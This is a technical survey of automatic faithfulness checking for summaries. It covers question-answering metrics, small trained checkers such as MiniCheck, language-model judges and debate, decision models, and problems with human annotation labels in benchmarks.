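A question about a faithful summary should get the same answer from the summary as from the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, turned this idea into a metric called QAGS, which works in four steps:

1. A program picks names and noun phrases from the summary as possible answers.
2. A language model writes questions to fit those answers, and the program keeps the 20 most probable.
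3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The program measures the word overlap between the two answers, from 0 to 1, and averages it over the questions.

One of their examples is a rugby report in which Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. The summary credited the try to Kevin Sinfield, so the question "Who scored their first try of the season?" gets a different name from each text and scores 0. A question about the number of matches gets "six matches" from both and scores 1.

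QAGS correlated with human judgements much better than metrics that measure word overlap with a reference summary. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its correlation was 0.545, against 0.297 for the best overlap metric. On BBC summaries, which rephrase their source more, it reached only 0.175, but the overlap metrics did even worse. Cutting the number of questions from 20 to ten lowered the correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries to 0.412.

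*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) adds questions written from the source to those written from the summary, and checks whether the summary answers them. This measures coverage, and a trained component gives more weight to important questions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the scores from the two sets of questions. The added questions made the metric worse at measuring faithfulness alone. The full score had a correlation of 0.420 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.465 for the questions written from the summary.

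Comparing answers by word overlap also causes errors. Scialom and colleagues point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" mean the same thing but share no words, so a correct answer scores 0. The method is also slow. In Laban and colleagues' test, QuestEval processed 23 articles a minute, about a nineteenth of SummaC's speed. Both metrics still appear in recent work, such as *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarisation for less-resourced languages.

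Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that question answering is bad at locating errors, even though each question tests one phrase. The main problem is that a question about a correct phrase can contain an error from elsewhere in the summary. In one example, a summary correctly says that somebody collects matchbox labels but adds an invented "for the past 15 years". The program tests "matchbox labels" with the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't mention that period, so a good question-answering model finds no answer, and the metric marks "matchbox labels" as wrong.

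In QAFactEval, a successor to QAGS, 93% of the questions about one set of unfaithful BBC summaries contained material that the article lacked. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval recognised 92.8% of the correct phrases when the question was free of errors, but only 65.4% when it contained such material. On the BBC summaries, the figures were 65.4% and 63.8% respectively.

Shorter questions include fewer errors but can have several right answers. For example, if a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, the program might generate the question "Where was there heavy rain?" If the article also names Norfolk and Lincolnshire, the metric may count Cambridgeshire as an error. Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better questions would help by having people write 2,186 of them, but these located errors no better than the automatic ones. Checking whether each important word of the summary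 occurs in the article worked better than QuestEval or QAFactEval on all three test sets.

The problem matters less for a verdict on a whole summary, because a question can only pick up an error if the summary contains one, but it would distort a support rate. Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment models instead. They note that a question long enough to be unambiguous contains nearly the whole summary sentence, so answering it is already close to an entailment check. Comparing the two answers adds another chance for mistakes.

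### Small trained checkers

AlignScore (2023) takes a maximum and then a mean, as SummaC does, but compares each summary sentence with much larger pieces of the source. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes the procedure. The program cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these. If a sentence scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 against three chunks, it counts as 0.9. The whole pump log fits in one chunk, so the model receives the stop and the restart together. If the two entries were many pages apart, no chunk would contain both, and AlignScore would have the same difficulty as SummaC.

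AlignScore's training data consisted of 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. Its developers converted each example into a pair of texts with a label or score for how well the texts agree.

*MiniCheck* used only 35,000 examples but made them difficult. FactCC's training data paired an intact article with a damaged claim, whereas most of MiniCheck's unfaithful examples pair an intact claim with a damaged document. One method starts from a claim written by a person:

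1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of them, so that it no longer supports the claim.

Without the restart time, the pump log would no longer support the claim about the downtime. To learn the difference between the two versions, a model has to combine facts from several sentences and notice when one is missing. A second method deletes sentences one at a time from real documents and checks which claims the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The other 21,000 came from a standard entailment dataset and were examples that earlier models had got wrong.

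The next table gives results from 2024 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets with about 13,000 test claims.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 1.4 billion | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC, simple version | 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
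| Claude 3 Opus | Not published | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Not published | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4 for less than a four-hundredth of the price. SummaC's more complex version scored only 62.1%, below the simple version it had beaten in 2021. The 2021 test allowed a separate threshold for each dataset and this one didn't, which may explain part of the reversal. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On answers to questions written by experts, none of the checkers scored above 60%.

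MiniCheck gives no reason for its verdict and doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones. Its additional training data was entirely in English. Despite these limits, the approach has remained competitive. *HalluTree*, a 2025 paper by Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, reports 76.1% for a larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck, and 72.6% for GPT-4o on five of the ten datasets.

### Language-model judges: one rating or many verdicts

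A general language model can check a summary without special training, because the prompt describes the task. The method that takes the least computation is to show the model the source and the whole summary and ask for a rating, such as consistency from 1 to 5. G-Eval, a well-known method from 2023, gives the model a written rubric. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes it alongside FActScore, which gives a verdict on each claim.

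A rating takes only one call, but the number is hard to interpret. A 4 could mean one serious error in a long summary or several trivial ones. Unlike verdicts on separate claims, it also doesn't show where the errors are.

Xie and Ni's system for correcting news summaries judges each claim separately. One model extracts up to ten claims, so any further claims in a long summary would go unchecked. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, vote on each extracted claim. The system also uses Wikipedia and the web, so its verdicts don't measure only faithfulness to the source.

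The order of the judge's output may matter too. If the prompt asks for evidence first, the judge copies the relevant passage from the source and then gives its verdict. A program can check that the passage occurs in the source, and a reader can see what the verdict is based on. If the verdict comes first, the quoted passage can't influence it, because a language model writes its output in order. Quoting works less well for unsupported claims, because there is no passage to quote and the judge has to infer the lack of support from a failed search.

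Researchers have more often tested a related method, in which the judge reasons step by step before giving its verdict. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), this raised Llama 3's balanced accuracy by only 0.1 to 3.1 points, depending on the dataset. The gain may differ for newer models.

### Debate between judges

Koupaee and colleagues observed that judges often overlook errors in fluent summaries but can find them when told in the prompt that the summary is unfaithful. Their method, MADISSE, uses this by running four copies of a language model, called agents, on the same summary. The prompts assign two agents the position that the summary is faithful and the other two the position that it is unfaithful, regardless of which is true.

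The agents then debate for up to three rounds. In each round, every agent receives the earlier arguments and gives a new verdict with a reason, so it can abandon its assigned position. The debate stops early if all four agree. If they still disagree after the last round, several more copies of the model read the final arguments, and their majority verdict is used.

The table shows balanced accuracy with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. MeetingBank contains summaries of meetings, MediaSum of interviews, and the other two of news articles.

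| Method | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, verdict only | 68.2% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| One judge, reasoning first | 68.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% | 68.2% |
| Debate without assigned positions | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
| Debate with assigned positions | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from assigning positions to the agents. Without assigned positions, debate did little better than a single judge except on MediaSum, presumably because agents that agree from the start have nothing to debate.

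Debate can take twelve replies and several final verdicts per summary, while a single judge needs only one reply. Running three separate debates and pooling the agents' votes raised the MeetingBank result to 78.1% but lowered the BBC result slightly, to 73.6%. Debate also wrongly flagged faithful summaries more often. It is therefore most useful for judges that miss errors, and could worsen the results of a judge that already raises too many false alarms.

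### Separate routes for stated and inferred claims

Some claims only need to be found in the source, while others have to be worked out from it. "Ruiz replaced the seal" is in the pump log, but checking "the pump was down for just under two hours" requires subtracting one time from another. HalluTree, the method of Oomen and colleagues, handles the two kinds of claim differently. GPT-4o splits the summary into clause-sized claims and labels each as directly stated, inferred or uncheckable. The program ignores the uncheckable ones.

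Two small checkers, MiniCheck and LettuceDetect, assess the directly stated claims. The program rejects a claim only if both checkers reject it. GPT-4o then looks for relevant passages to show the reader, but these don't affect the verdict.

For an inferred claim, the language model collects supporting facts from the source, arithmetic or elementary knowledge before it gives a verdict. It then writes out the argument as numbered premises and steps, checks each step and changes the verdict if it finds a mistake. For the downtime, the premises would be the stop at 14:10 and the restart at 16:00, and the conclusion a gap of an hour and fifty minutes. The program arranges all of this as a tree, with the summary at the top, the claims below it and the evidence for each claim at the bottom. The verdict on the whole summary follows the strict rule.

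HalluTree averaged 74.6% on the five datasets, two points above GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning but below Bespoke-MiniCheck's 76.1%. It did best on Wikipedia claims that often need inference, scoring 83.7% to Bespoke-MiniCheck's 83.0%. Its main advantage is that a reader can find the step where an argument goes wrong.

Oomen and colleagues also tested each route alone. Sending every claim to the small checkers reduced the average to 67.2%, and treating every claim as inferred reduced it to 72.6%. This suggests separating the claims helps, but the first comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. MiniCheck alone scored 73.5% on the same datasets, so something in the route for stated claims must be weak. The most likely cause is the rule that either checker can approve a claim, which lets more errors through. Allowing elementary knowledge as evidence is also risky, since the model could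 use it to approve a detail that the source doesn't contain.

### Decision models

Decision models are a recent alternative to judges that write text. A decision model takes a question and a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each. Because it writes no explanation, it is fast and cheap to run. In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general language model from OpenAI prompted to give a verdict and a probability (*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, 2026).

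One of their tests checks agreement with a source, using 2,675 responses from older language models. Human annotators had marked unsupported or contradictory passages in 943 of them. Each judge received the source, the instruction and the whole response, and had to decide whether the response contained any such passage. The table counts the responses that each judge wrongly accepted (false acceptances) or wrongly flagged (false alarms).

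| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 82.7% | 31% | 3% | $0.09 |
| jev (TypeSafe AI) | 82.5% | 21% | 14% | $0.22 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 75.8% | 41% | 7% | $0.18 |
| clef (Cloudflare) | 68.2% | 60% | 3% | $1.09 |
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | $0.44 |
| gpt-6-sol (OpenAI, writes text) | 82.7% | 6% | 29% | $10.97 |

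Perplexity's model matched gpt-6-sol in balanced accuracy at less than a hundredth of the cost, and took 0.3 seconds per response instead of 2. But the two make opposite mistakes, so they would give very different scores. The annotators judged 65% of the responses to be free of errors. The figures in the table imply that Perplexity's model would classify about 74% as error-free and gpt-6-sol about 48%.

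Perplexity's model often misses isolated errors. It flagged 96% of the responses with three or more marked passages but only 57% of those with one, while gpt-6-sol flagged 91% of those with one. This matters for modern summaries, which may well contain only one mistake.

The tie may also not hold for summaries, because the test combines summarisation with question answering and writing text from structured data. Perplexity's model led by 86% to 79% on the structured data, so gpt-6-sol was probably ahead on at least some of the rest. The judges assessed whole responses, and they might do better or worse on separate claims.

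The probabilities help show which verdicts should be checked again. Liu and colleagues tested a cascade, in which the most accurate decision model judges every response and passes on those with the least certain verdicts. In the source test, Perplexity's model passed its uncertain cases to jev. The cascade reached 84.6%, about two points better than either gpt-6-sol or Perplexity's model alone, and cost only a few per cent as much as gpt-6-sol. They chose the share of cases to pass on using the same responses they tested it on, which favours the cascade. Choosing it on separate responses lowered the results by at most about half a point.

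A majority vote among the three best decision models did worse than Perplexity's model alone, because two weaker models could outvote it. The cascade avoids this by keeping the confident verdicts, but that means it can't correct confident mistakes. Across all five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, most of the decision models made between 10% and 30% of their mistakes with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. For gpt-6-sol the share was 69%, so its confidence would be a poor guide to which verdicts to recheck.

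## What counts as supported, and do human annotators agree?

Different readers could give the claim about the worn seal any of the three labels. "Unsupported" fits the definitions best, because the log would contradict only a claim that someone had established the cause.

Researchers measure a checker's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human labels. If those labels are wrong or depend on who gave them, the measured accuracy is unreliable.

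### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to seven kinds of claim that often cause trouble. All the entries are invented, and the lost hedge entry comes from a different log than the others.

| Hard case | Record | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Stop at 14:10, restart at 16:00 | The pump was down for two hours | Depends on rounding |
| Common knowledge | Ruiz replaced the seal | Ruiz replaced a part that prevents leaks | Depends on outside knowledge |
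| Plain-language restatement | 16:00, pump restarted | The pump was started again at four in the afternoon | Supported |
| Causal inference | Seal replaced; cause not established | A worn seal caused the stoppage | Unsupported |
| Plan reported as done | Inspection planned for 10 March | The second inspection took place on 10 March | Unsupported |
| Lost hedge | Seal possibly worn | The seal was worn | Unsupported |
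| Partial support | Ruiz replaced the seal | Ruiz replaced the seal and the filter | Unsupported as a whole |

Ding and colleagues give their judges a rule that settles several of these cases. A summary may be weaker or less certain than the document, but not stronger or more certain. The worn-seal claim fails because it is more certain than the log, while "a worn seal may have caused the stoppage" would probably pass.

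People often miss violations of this rule. *Averaging Bias* lists examples that human annotators accepted. One sentence stated that a city will provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing, when the source reported only a recommendation to approve the terms. Another stated that a resolution passed with unanimous support, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it", which establishes only a majority.

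Rounding is harder to settle with a general rule. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example of a claim that has 1000 where the document has 1000.3. Whether the claim is supported depends on how exact the number needs to be in that context.

Plain wording can also add meaning. In an example from Koupaee and colleagues, a "converted trawler" in the article became a "fishing boat" in the summary. A trawler is a fishing boat, but a converted one may have another use. In another of their examples, the article reported that parents rescued a boy from a pit, and the summary added that they jumped in. The article doesn't describe how they reached him, though jumping in is a natural way to picture the scene.

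Whether a claim is only partly supported depends in part on how the splitter divides the text. If it puts the seal and the filter in separate claims, one is supported and the other isn't. Larger claims that are partly supported may need their own label, such as "Partially Supported" in *FABLES* (2024), a study of book summaries. Many benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing checkers) count these claims as unsupported.

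### Two labels or three?

Two labels, supported and not supported, are enough to calculate a support rate, and they also make agreement easier. If one annotator calls the worn-seal claim contradicted and another calls it unsupported, both reject it, so with two labels they agree. Seo and colleagues merge the two kinds of rejection for this kind of comparison. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators choose between Supported, Supplementary, Contradicted and Not Mentioned, then counted the first two as faithful and the other two as unfaithful.

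The argument for three labels is that the two kinds of error need different corrections. An editor can correct the inspection date from the log, but has to delete the pump's age or look it up elsewhere. The evidence also differs, since an unsupported claim has no passage to quote. In *FABLES*, whenever annotators gave no evidence for a verdict, it was because they had found nothing in the book that supported or contradicted the claim.

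It therefore makes sense to collect three labels and merge them for the score, since the distinction can't be recovered later from two. But a third label doesn't settle the disagreement with a reader who accepts the worn-seal claim, because that disagreement is about what counts as support.

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat true details that are missing from the source or reference. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), annotators compare a model's answer with a reference answer, but they don't penalise a detail that the reference lacks if they can verify it elsewhere. Labels made under that rule measure factual correctness, not faithfulness, so a checker's scores are hard to compare across benchmarks with different rules.

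### Claims that need outside knowledge

Ding and colleagues created a separate class for claims that follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. With E for knowledge about the world, a sentence s is "Out-Dependent" on a document D if:

D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s

Some summary sentences follow from the document only when it is combined with outside knowledge, which doesn't include knowledge of the language. For example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. The summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket will call this supported, but others won't find it in the article.

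Another class, "Ambiguous", covers sentences whose correct label depends on how they are read. One summary said a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

The VeriGray dataset contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by older and newer models. Two graduate students labelled the sentences, searching the web when the document didn't settle a claim and saving the pages they relied on. About 74% of the sentences were supported, 15% were contradicted or fabricated, 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

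How unclear sentences are counted can change a model's error rate considerably. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were contradicted or fabricated, and another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Its error rate is about 6% if outside knowledge is acceptable and could be as high as 22% if it isn't.

Ding and colleagues first tested judges without the unclear sentences. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and found 71% of the unfaithful sentences. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck reached 60.8% and found only 26%. GPT-5's result may be slightly too high, because it was one of five models whose disagreements prompted the annotators to review their labels.

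All the general language models did badly on the Out-Dependent class, mostly labelling its sentences as supported. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly use knowledge from their training. For example, a model trained on text about the green jacket may fill in its meaning even though the article never explains it. Showing GPT-5 passages from the annotators' saved web pages made its Out-Dependent verdicts more precise but didn't help it find more of these sentences.

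The judges were better at recognising easy cases. The dataset separates sentences that restate the document from those that need some inference. If GPT-5 was given the web pages and accepted only the sentences it considered explicit restatements, it could approve more than 60% of the sentences with an error rate below 4%. People could then concentrate on the rest.

### How much do annotators agree?

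Researchers noticed early that people disagree about faithfulness. In a pilot study for *FEQA* (2020), crowdworkers couldn't agree whether "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday" was faithful. After the pilot, annotators decided whether a sentence made sense before judging its faithfulness. Modern models rarely write such nonsense, so the remaining disagreements are mostly about meaning.

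Koupaee and colleagues had linguists check 770 sentences from meeting summaries for ambiguity. The linguists found 131 (17%) that a careful reader could call either faithful or unfaithful. This is far more than the 1% in VeriGray, mainly because Koupaee and colleagues define ambiguity more broadly, including implicit inferences and details taken out of context. When these sentences were removed, the verdicts of every judge they tested moved closer to the human labels.

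Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) studied 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. They asked two groups of four online workers whether each summary was faithful, and counted it as faithful if at least three in a group accepted it. The Amazon Mechanical Turk group accepted 97% of the summaries, the Upwork group accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted 45% when they did the task themselves.

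They then paid three Upwork workers to check every sentence and explain each error. The workers' agreement was very high, at 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers also labelled the summaries separately and then discussed their differences. But they found errors in 19 summaries that the workers had passed, and missed errors that the workers had caught in 11 others. Before their discussion, all three researchers had agreed on only 46% of the summaries.

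In a third method, new workers saw a GPT-4-generated list of possible errors, which led them to find more real errors but also to accept false ones. After Subbiah and colleagues removed the false ones and merged the results of all three methods, the share of faithful summaries fell from 63.5% to 37.5%. Stories depend on implication more than news or maintenance logs do, so the drop is probably smaller for ordinary factual text. High agreement still shows only that annotators apply similar standards, since they can all miss the same detail.

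### Do people overlook one bad sentence?

*Averaging Bias* proposes that people label a summary faithful when most of it is right, even if they are supposed to apply the strict rule. It tests this by having five open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and three sizes of Qwen3) judge every sentence in four benchmarks that have one label per summary.

The paper takes both the minimum and the mean of each judge's sentence verdicts. The minimum applies the strict rule, and the mean is the support rate with sentences as the units. If people followed the strict rule and the judge made no mistakes, the minimum would match the human labels perfectly and the mean would match them less well. So if the mean matches at least as well as the minimum, this suggests that people are more lenient than the strict rule.

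| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges whose mean fitted better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

With the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the mean correlated with the HaluEval labels at 0.47 and the minimum at 0.39. On DiverSumm, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.41 and 0.40. A simulation in the paper indicates that a small gap doesn't rule out the bias, because the gap on DiverSumm would be zero even if 40% of the labels came from averaging.

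The last two columns come from a manual review. The researchers looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which every judge had flagged at least one sentence, and reviewed up to 25 per benchmark. Of the 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged, they confirmed 61 as errors. One of these put Barcelona six points clear, but in the article the manager was six games from the title. Some other confirmed errors were website text that an annotator might reasonably ignore, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news".

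The main difficulty is that the study uses judges to test people. A false alarm on one sentence changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only a little, so an error-prone judge can make the mean look better even when people are strict. The judges are also prompted to reject doubtful sentences, which increases this risk. The paper therefore calculates the judge error rate above which the test becomes invalid, which is 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, any error rate below 50% is acceptable.

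The researchers estimated the judges' error rates by labelling 25 summaries from each benchmark themselves. All the estimates were below the limits, but the samples were small. The paper states that the 95% confidence intervals are also below the limits, but its detailed results contradict this. On AggreFact-CNN, the upper ends of the intervals range from 22% to 26%, all above the limit. The calculation also assumes that false acceptances and false alarms are equally likely, which may not be true with such a cautious prompt.

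The two benchmarks with the clearest results have other problems. HaluEval assumes that the original reference summaries are faithful and pairs them with false ones written by ChatGPT, so it has no human verdicts on its summaries. It can show that its labels are wrong, but not that people judge a summary by averaging over its sentences. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers and other texts that aren't summaries, and 54% of the sentences in its sample were fragments or too unclear to label. Only 4% of the sampled texts had both faithful and unfaithful sentences, which a text needs in order to distinguish the mean of its sentence scores from the minimum.

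DiverSumm is better suited to the test, since 72% of its sampled summaries were mixed, but the judges split three to two on it. For 300 of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual errors rather than giving an overall impression, and a single marked error made the summary unfaithful. An error they missed in those summaries is more likely to be an oversight than a result of averaging.

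A follow-up experiment provides cleaner evidence. The researchers took about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled one by one and split each into about five claims. The mean fitted the human labels better for every judge on both datasets. All five judges found an unsupported claim in 13.9% of the "faithful" sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other, but the researchers confirmed only 9 of the 20 cases they checked.

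The study therefore gives good evidence that benchmarks contain summaries wrongly labelled faithful, but the reason is less clear. Annotators may notice a small error and still label the summary faithful, or they may miss the error, and the correlations can't distinguish the two.

### Wrong labels in benchmarks

Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models judged each example. If at least one disagreed with the human label, another model assessed whether the reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples, and two of the researchers read each one. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases. In the other 68, the models were clearly mistaken.

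Together, wrong and ambiguous labels made up about 16% of the examples. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many unclear claims and balanced the labels. They also didn't check examples where all four models agreed with the label, so mistakes shared by the models and the label remain.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the checkers. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine, although its F1 score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second as its score rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Part of this change may come from the method, since Seo and colleagues used four models to select which labels people would review. They left those four out of the ranking, but similar models could still benefit.

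The same selection may explain why o1 scored 9.4 on the ambiguous cases while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. These cases were included because a strong model had disagreed with the label, so other strong models were likely to disagree too.

Most of the problems affected claims that the benchmarks had labelled unsupported. The number of unsupported claims fell from 869 to 693, while the number of supported claims rose slightly. But in *Averaging Bias*, the confirmed errors were in summaries that people had accepted. Each study searched for a different kind of mistake, so these results don't show that annotators are generally too strict or too lenient.

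In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed two older sets of news summaries. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original label, two reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on the first set and 55 of 63 on the second. The reviewers had seen the models' explanations, which may have swayed them as GPT-4's suggestions swayed the workers in *STORYSUMM*. The two reviewers agreed with each other in 88% of the disputed cases on the first set and 83% on the second.

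### What disagreement shows about a checker

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims and 70 wrong labels. A perfect checker matches 930 labels and scores 93%. Another checker repeats all 70 of the annotators' mistakes and makes 40 of its own. It scores 96%, although 110 of its verdicts are wrong. A lead of a few points on such a benchmark may only show that a checker repeats more of the annotators' mistakes.

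Better labels can also reveal a gap between automatic methods and experts that poor labels hide. Against the workers' labels in *STORYSUMM*, the best automatic method had a balanced accuracy of 67.1%, almost the same as the researchers' 68.7%. Against the merged labels, the method scored 65.3% and the researchers 85.8%, though the merged labels favour the researchers because they include every error the researchers had found.

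Large differences are more informative than small ones. Label errors are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-5 and MiniCheck on VeriGray, especially since that comparison leaves out the unclear sentences. If a checker rejects many more claims than people do, they are applying different standards, but we can't tell from the numbers which standard is right.

To find out whether the original label or the checker's verdict is right, somebody has to reread the disputed claims without seeing either. The reader needs written rules for rounding, outside knowledge and partial support, or the new labels will be as inconsistent as the old ones. The review should also include a random sample of claims on which the checker and the annotators agreed, because mistakes they share can't appear among the disputes.

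## How often do language-model judges give the wrong verdict, and in which direction?

On the main public test, the best judges disagree with the human labels about a fifth of the time. The comparison of decision models with gpt-6-sol showed that judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes, with one accepting unsupported summaries and another rejecting supported ones.

### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

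MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4 in 2024 on LLM-AggreFact, a test collection that now has 29,320 claims in 11 datasets, drawn from news summaries, meetings, Wikipedia and long answers to questions. The final score is the average balanced accuracy across the datasets, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the newest scores in *GauntletScore*, using the leaderboard as it stood on 15 November 2026. The best published system was nimble-v4-max, a decision model from Bespoke Labs, which scored 79.5%. Four other decision models scored between 78.5% and 79.0%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, also scored 79.5%. It asks two decision models questions about each claim, and adds a general language model unless both confidently find the claim supported. It counts a contradiction only if two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the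 company that sells the system, but they froze it before the test, ran it once and published its verdict on every claim.

These scores are only slightly better than those of 2024. The leaderboard has since added one dataset, RAGTruth, whose scores are higher than average. On the other ten, nimble-v4-max averages about 78%, three points more than GPT-4 scored in 2024. Wrong and disputable labels probably hold the scores down. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, the leading systems all score between 59% and 61%. The order of the top systems means little, since GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval is two points wide. The labels are also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

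Hobbs and Hinson also give separate error rates for the three models in their system. They don't identify the models, but call the decision models Reader A and Reader B and the general language model Reader C.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A (decision model) | 77.9% | 33.4% | 10.9% |
| Reader B (decision model) | 77.3% | 33.7% | 11.6% |
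| Reader C (general model, on 2,992 claims) | 79.6% | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 22.8% | 18.1% |

Reader C is less than two points more accurate than Reader A, but it accepts far fewer unsupported claims and rejects almost twice as many supported ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) also compares a decision model with a large general model that matches its accuracy, and finds that they make different errors.

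How a judge's mistakes affect the support rate also depends on how common unsupported claims are. In RAGTruth, annotators labelled 15,102 claims as supported and 1,269 as unsupported. Reader A wrongly flags 7.3% of the supported claims (about 1,100) and correctly flags 78.9% of the unsupported ones (about 1,000), so more than half of its flags are false alarms if the labels are right. Its verdicts would give a support rate of 87%, lower than the labels' 92%, even though it is much more likely to accept an unsupported claim than to reject a supported one. The bias can be corrected if both error rates are known.

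The judges' errors also depend on the kind of text. In AggreFact-CNN, each item is a news summary of several sentences, and 57 of the 558 summaries are unsupported. Reader A accepted 36 of those 57, and GauntletScore accepted 24. In eight of the 15 cases that only GauntletScore got right, it did so because it checked the summary one sentence at a time and found a single wrong detail. The same strictness led it to reject 29% of the supported claims in WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, compared with 12% for Reader A. GauntletScore often rejected these claims because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

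### Why scores on FaithBench are lower

FaithBench contains 75 articles, each with summaries by ten language models. Its developers picked articles on which detectors (programs that flag unfaithful text) had often given conflicting verdicts, and human annotators then marked the errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested a range of detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets. With one prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 82% on older news summaries, 83% on the summaries in RAGTruth and 76% on meeting summaries, but only 66% on FaithBench. Bespoke-MiniCheck scored 79% or 80% on the first three and 56% on FaithBench. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result on FaithBench, at 69%.

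The way the articles were chosen explains much of the drop. When two detectors disagree about a summary, one is right and the other is wrong, so their accuracy over all such summaries averages 50%, however good they are on the rest. FaithBench selects whole articles, so it also includes some easier summaries, but it leaves out most articles that are easy for detectors. Its scores show how judges perform on difficult cases and would greatly overstate their error rate on ordinary ones. The detectors used to select the articles are at a particular disadvantage. Selecting by disagreement also can't find errors that every detector misses.

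FaithJudge, the method that Tamber and colleagues propose, gives the judge human annotations of the other nine summaries of the same article before it assesses a summary. The annotations include the passages that annotators marked, the matching parts of the article and a label for each error. With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose to 84%. It accepted 74 of 396 unfaithful summaries (19%) and flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%). With more examples, it found more errors but also raised slightly more false alarms. The examples probably show the judge which details models tend to get wrong in that article and how strict the annotators were.

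FaithJudge needs people to annotate several summaries of each article first, so it can't judge summaries of a new document. It is better suited to comparing new models on a fixed set of articles. Among the 45 possible pairs of ten models, FaithJudge ranked six in the opposite order to the annotators. Vectara's older detector, which the company uses for a public leaderboard, reversed 16. The judges in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better on FaithBench even without examples.

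### Absent claims are harder than contradicted ones

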